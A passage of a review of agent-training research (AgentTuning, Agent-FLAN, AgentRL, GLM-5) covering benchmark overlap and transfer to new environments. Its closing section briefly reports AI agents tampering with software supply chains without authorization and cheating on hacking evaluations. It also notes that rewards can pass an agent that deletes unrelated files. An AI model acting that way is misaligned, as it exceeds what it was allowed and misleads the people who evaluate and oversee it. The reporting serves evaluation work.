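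Leaked items can't explain the household result. AgentLM-70B solved 43 of the 50 tasks, while Llama-2-70B solved 3. Assuming AgentLM-70B solved all six dirty tasks, excluding them leaves 37 solved out of 44, or 84%. But the check also shows how similar the training and test tasks are. Only 3 of the 200 shopping tasks counted as clean, meaning that matches covered less than 20% of the text, because the requests all follow a few templates.

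In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) showed more clearly how much the models depend on such familiar wording. They retrained Agent-FLAN, a successor to AgentTuning that trains partly on AgentInstruct, on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and it solved 67.2% of household tasks. Then they changed the wording of the permitted actions, and updated the instructions and the simulator to match. When "clean … with" became "clean … using", success fell to 21.6%. Across four such changes it averaged 38.2%. Meta's Llama 3 chat model, without agent training, scored 22.4% on the original wording, and its score hardly changed with the new wordings.

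They also retrained the model without the household runs, which were only 672 of its 34,440 examples, and its household score dropped to 1.5%. So nearly all of its skill on household tasks came from those runs, and much of it was tied to exact phrases. AgentLM was not in this experiment, but its 86% on household tasks may depend on the same things.

Fu and colleagues conclude more broadly that this kind of training transfers poorly. Agent-FLAN did worse than Meta's chat model on three held-out tests, scoring, for example, 25.0% against 45.5% on BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms and objects. This is weaker evidence against AgentTuning than it looks, because Meta had trained its chat model extensively to follow instructions, while Agent-FLAN's main results here appear to leave out general conversations. The researchers treat adding ShareGPT as a separate variant, so the main setup seems closer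 to AgentTuning's agent-only condition, which had already failed at this size. When they added ShareGPT, held-out scores improved, as Zeng and colleagues had also found.

### Attempts to improve the recipe

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-FLAN*, argued that AgentTuning's data mixes training in reasoning with training in output format. When they trained a model, the loss on format quickly dropped to 0.04 while the loss on content stayed at 0.54, so the model was learning the format well before it learned to choose good actions. They therefore rewrote most of the agent runs in the data as ordinary dialogue and gave more weight to reasoning than to picking the right tool.

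To separate the effect of this redesign from that of extra data, Agent-FLAN also trained a 7B model with AgentTuning's method on the same amount of data. That model averaged 38.2 on the paper's held-out tests, compared with 41.7 for the Agent-FLAN model and 31.7 for the original AgentLM-7B. The extra data, most of it from a large set of tool-use examples, therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the 10-point improvement over AgentLM, and the redesign for 3.5.

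Chen, Liu and colleagues also claim that existing methods introduce hallucinations, meaning that models call tools that do not exist or answer plain questions in the format of an agent. Their results support this claim for FireAct but not for AgentTuning. On their test, where higher is better, Llama-2-7B without agent training scored 78.7, AgentLM-7B 80.6, their own AgentTuning model 84.5, and FireAct 40.4. Agent-FLAN scored 89.1 after training on examples in which the right response was to call no tool.

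Keeping only the runs in which GPT-4 succeeds removes hard tasks and makes the training set too easy. Song and colleagues addressed this in AgentBank, a set of 51,287 trajectories from 16 tasks, by turning many failed runs into usable ones. In some environments, they showed GPT-4 its failed run and the correct answer, asked for a new run, and executed the actions to check that they worked.

AgentInstruct's bias toward easier tasks seems mild. Untrained Llama-2-7B scored 17.8 on its shopping tasks and 15.8 on the official test, so the tasks that survived filtering were a little easier. Recovering the hard cases, as AgentBank did, made almost no difference to shopping performance. A model trained on 300 of AgentInstruct's shopping runs scored 62.4 on the official test, and one trained on 300 from AgentBank scored 62.8.

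Training on more runs from a wider range of tasks made a larger difference. Song and colleagues' 13B model averaged 35.5 on held-out tasks, against AgentLM's 23.3. Its score rose with both the number of tasks and the number of runs, though the gains from more runs were flattening out. When they removed the written thoughts from the 7B model's training data, its held-in score barely changed, but its held-out score fell from 29.5 to 22.8.

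Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they found that training on agent runs alone does improve held-out scores if there are enough runs. But it still damaged general ability. Without ShareGPT in the mixture, their 7B model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 47.7% to 23.1%, about what a model would get by guessing among four options.

Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o invent environments and write runs with at least two mistakes, each followed by a correction. They trained the model on the corrections but not on the mistakes. The model solved 44.8% of household tasks without having trained on any, and 14.4% of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 1.1% for Agent-FLAN. *ATLaS* (2025) trained only on the critical steps of expert runs, about 30% of the tokens. This gave better results on held-out tasks than training on whole runs.

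Transfer to new environments is still unsolved. *AgentRM* (2025) found that fine-tuning made models worse on held-out tasks, so it left the original model unchanged and used a second model to score possible actions. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that unseen environments remain difficult even after reinforcement learning, and that training on several environments helps. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) addresses the supply of such training data by converting scattered collections of agent runs into one format. Models trained on the combined data improved at coding, web browsing and research, and on AgentBench itself.

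## Reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and what the scores say about capability

AgentTuning's models learned by imitating GPT-4's successful runs. Two years later, the Tsinghua group's *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train open models on their own attempts in five of AgentBench's environments. Dong is the last of the paper's 14 authors. The two lead authors, Hanchen Zhang and Xiao Liu, had also helped build AgentBench as co-authors.

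### AgentBench FC

The researchers first rebuilt part of the test as AgentBench FC, released in October 2025. "FC" stands for function calling, in which a model names a tool and its arguments in a fixed, machine-readable format. The new version keeps the household, database, knowledge graph, operating system and web shopping tasks, and leaves out the card game, the puzzles and web browsing.

In the database tasks, the model now runs SQL by calling the tool `execute_sql`, instead of writing it as ordinary text, and submits its answer with `commit_final_answer`. The household tasks have a single tool, `take_action`, whose argument must be one of the permitted actions. Each environment runs in its own container, so a crash in one session does not bring down the others. A central controller manages thousands of runs at once.

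Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring. They test at a temperature of 0.8 and average four runs per task, whereas AgentBench used one run at a temperature of 0. Web shopping no longer gives partial credit. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

Function calling doesn't eliminate format errors. In one household task, putting a saltshaker in a drawer, the open model Qwen2.5-14B kept trying actions such as "look" without using the tool, and failed all four runs. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B could not produce valid tool calls in the household environment until the researchers showed it a worked example.

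### How AgentRL trains a model

The household and shopping environments came with official training tasks. For the other three, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to generate tasks, and added questions from BIRD, the SQL collection also used in AgentTuning.

The model attempts each training task eight times. A correct run earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, while a run that exceeds the limit on rounds or length earns −0.2. An existing method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares the eight attempts with one another:

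advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of the eight attempts succeed and six end with a wrong answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

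The Qwen models began this training without first imitating recorded runs. GLM-4-9B, the only GLM model in the study, first needed a little fine-tuning to learn the function-calling format.

Agent runs vary greatly in length, so if the system waits for every run to finish before it updates the model, the processors that handled short runs sit idle. AgentRL gives generation and training separate groups of processors. One group generates runs continuously, and after each update the other takes whatever runs have finished. Some runs then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. AgentRL limits this by capping the queue of finished runs and emptying it at every step.

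A model also tends to explore less as training goes on. To counter this, AgentRL uses cross-policy sampling, which picks one of several models at random for each action in a run. During training, it picks between the current model and an older copy updated less often. The older copy can lead the run into situations that the current model would no longer reach by itself.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a knowledge graph question about religious practices. GLM-4-9B worked out an answer and kept repeating it without calling a tool. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept calling tools with the wrong arguments. Each model failed alone, but a run that switched between them found the answer. The example slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the method uses two versions of one model, which probably differ much less than GLM and Llama do.

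The remaining problem is balancing the environments. If training used raw rewards, an environment with a maximum reward of 100 points would outweigh one with a maximum of 1. AgentRL puts all rewards on a common scale, but the environments still differ in difficulty.

Suppose a batch contains four tasks from an easy environment and four from a hard one, and all runs are equally long. In the easy environment, the model solves each task in half of its attempts, so every advantage is +1 or −1. In the hard environment, it always fails three tasks and solves the fourth in half of its attempts. Three quarters of the hard environment's advantages are therefore 0, and it has a quarter as much influence on the model as the easy one.

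AgentRL corrects for this separately in each environment by subtracting the mean advantage across all tokens from each token's advantage, then dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 1 for the easy environment and 0.5 for the hard one. The hard environment's nonzero advantages become +2 and −2, which doubles its influence.

### Scores in the five environments

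The figures below are success rates in percent.

| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 52.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 34.6 | 57.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking mode | 69.0 | 68.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 38.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 27.2 |
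| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 32.1 | 55.8 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with AgentRL | 92.4 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.5 | 52.1 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4-9B with AgentRL | 93.3 | 66.9 | 75.7 | 33.2 | 55.9 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with AgentRL | 91.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with AgentRL | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 70.4 |

All the trained models beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on average, but only the 32B model beats them in every environment. Two of its leads are too small to mean much, at 0.3 points over Claude Sonnet 4 on databases and 0.7 points over the thinking mode on operating system tasks. DeepSeek-R1, an open model without this training, scores 53.6 on the operating system tasks, higher than the 32B model.

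About three quarters of the 32B model's average lead over Claude's thinking mode comes from household and shopping tasks. These are the two environments with official training tasks, which Zeng and colleagues had already found to closely resemble the test tasks. AgentRL does not include a similar check for overlap.

The table in *AgentRL* also gives AgentTuning's 70B model an average of 51.4. That figure mixes measures, because its shopping score counts partial credit.

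To see what the new techniques contribute, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time from the training of a 14B model that averaged 65.0. The average fell to 60.7 without cross-policy sampling and to 59.4 without the normalization within each environment. Scores on the knowledge graph tasks fell most, by 12 to 13 points in each case. They repeated the tests but apparently not the training, so some of the difference could be chance. Both weaker versions still scored more than twice as high as the model before this training, which suggests that most of the gain comes from practicing the tasks.

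### Practice and general ability

The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, has only 3 billion parameters, but after training it averaged 60.0, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.2. It had been trained in the environments used for the test, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, GPT-5 had not. For a model trained this way, the score measures skill at these five kinds of task, so it can't support a comparison of general ability with a model that hasn't been trained on them.

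Steel.dev, which runs an outside tracker of AgentBench results, ranks the 32B model first with 70.4%, the figure in the paper. Its notes include both that the model trained in the test's environments and that it outperforms GPT-5, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will miss the training and why it matters. Steel.dev also warns that the tracker's entries are self-reported.

Still, practice in one environment might build skills that help in others. Zhang and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen2.5-14B, each in a different environment, and tested every copy in all five. They conclude that such models do well only in the environment where they trained, but comparing the copies with the untrained model gives a more mixed result.

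| Training environment | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Household | 89.7 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Database | 0.2 | 73.9 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 4.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 40.3 | 19.5 |
| Operating system | 5.7 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 |
| Web shopping | 0.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
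| All five | 91.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 58.5 |

Household and knowledge graph scores fell whenever the model trained on a different task. But operating system scores rose whichever task the model trained on, and the copy trained on database tasks scored higher on operating system tasks than the copy trained on them directly. Shopping tasks can hardly teach a model Linux, but they may teach it to call tools correctly and finish a run.

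Figures on how the runs ended support this reading. After training in all five environments, the 14B model finished 84.7% of its operating system runs, up from 54.8%. Dividing the success rate by the share of finished runs shows that about 47% of finished runs were correct before training and 51% after, so most of the improvement came from finishing more often. On databases, the model already finished 95.7% of its runs before training, so the rise in its score from 48.4 to 72.2 must reflect better answers.

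Zhang and colleagues also tested the 32B model on BFCL-v3, a function-calling benchmark that supplied no training tasks. The model's overall score rose from 59.9 to 61.4, and its score on multi-turn tasks rose from 16.2 to 19.2. It had gained 33 points in the training environments. The gain on BFCL-v3 was small even though the benchmark uses the same format as the training tasks, which makes it a fairly easy test of transfer. Five training environments may be too few to produce a larger gain.

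### Agent training in the GLM models

The GLM models offer some evidence about training on many more environments. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu and Tsinghua, lists Dong as an advisor. According to the report, the earlier GLM-4.5 learned agent tasks through repeated training on its own output and rewards for the final result. For GLM-5, the team built more than 10,000 environments from real software problems, along with thousands of terminal tasks and a large set of search questions.

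GLM-5's training reused several ideas from the group's earlier work. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on selected runs, as Zeng and colleagues had done with Llama 2. They kept mistakes in those runs but excluded them from the loss, so that the model learned to correct errors without learning to make them. During reinforcement learning, GLM-5 generated attempts on one set of processors while another set trained the model, much as in AgentRL, though with a different software framework, slime.

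Zhang and colleagues write that AutoGLM, the group's agent for operating graphical interfaces, uses AgentRL's algorithm and framework. The AutoGLM paper they cite is from 2024, a year before *AgentRL*, so they probably mean later versions of AutoGLM.

AgentBench doesn't appear among GLM-5's main results. The team instead reports newer tests, including SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can fix real software bugs, and Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. GLM-5 finished with $4,432, compared with $2,377 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7. Running a business was not among the three areas of agent training, so the higher balance may reflect general skill. But the team also changed the underlying model and its training data, so the gain can't be attributed to the training environments alone.

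A later release, GLM-5.3, allows a cleaner comparison because, according to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and every gain comes from post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected, and it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Post-training can evidently produce abilities that its designers did not fully foresee. However, hacking draws on many of the same skills as programming, so this is transfer between closely related fields.

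GLM-5's scores also depend on the software around the model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, the model scored 55.3% with its full history. With the same weights, it scored 62.0% when the program hid the results of all but the last five rounds, and 75.9% when the program also cleared the history of tool calls each time the text grew too long. AgentBench scores may therefore understate what some models can do, because the benchmark trims history by a fixed rule.

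### What safety assessors now test

AgentBench's tasks take an estimated 5 to 35 rounds, and their designers knew a solution to each one. Safety assessors now use much longer tasks without a prepared solution. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

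GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result shows what the models can do under those conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do to a defended company using the public version.

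A high AgentBench score would be poor evidence that a model can do such a task. A 3-billion-parameter model can solve more than 90% of the household tasks after reinforcement learning, and none of them requires hours of work toward a goal that may have no solution. A low score can also mislead, because AgentBench stops a knowledge graph run after 15 actions. AISI has found that raising limits on computing power changes how capable agents appear and how hard a task they can solve.

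AgentBench also doesn't measure harmful or unauthorized actions. Its database check would catch unwanted changes to a table, but the scripts for the operating system tasks check only what their writers thought to include, so an agent that completes the task but deletes an unrelated file can still pass. AgentRL's reward has the same gap because, apart from the penalty for exceeding limits, it depends only on whether the run reached the right result.

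Other tests measure this behavior directly. In September 2026 AISI published an evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an agent tampers without authorization with software that others rely on. In these simulations GPT-6 Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had also reported in July that it found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A success rate alone would count a run that reached the goal by cheating as a success.
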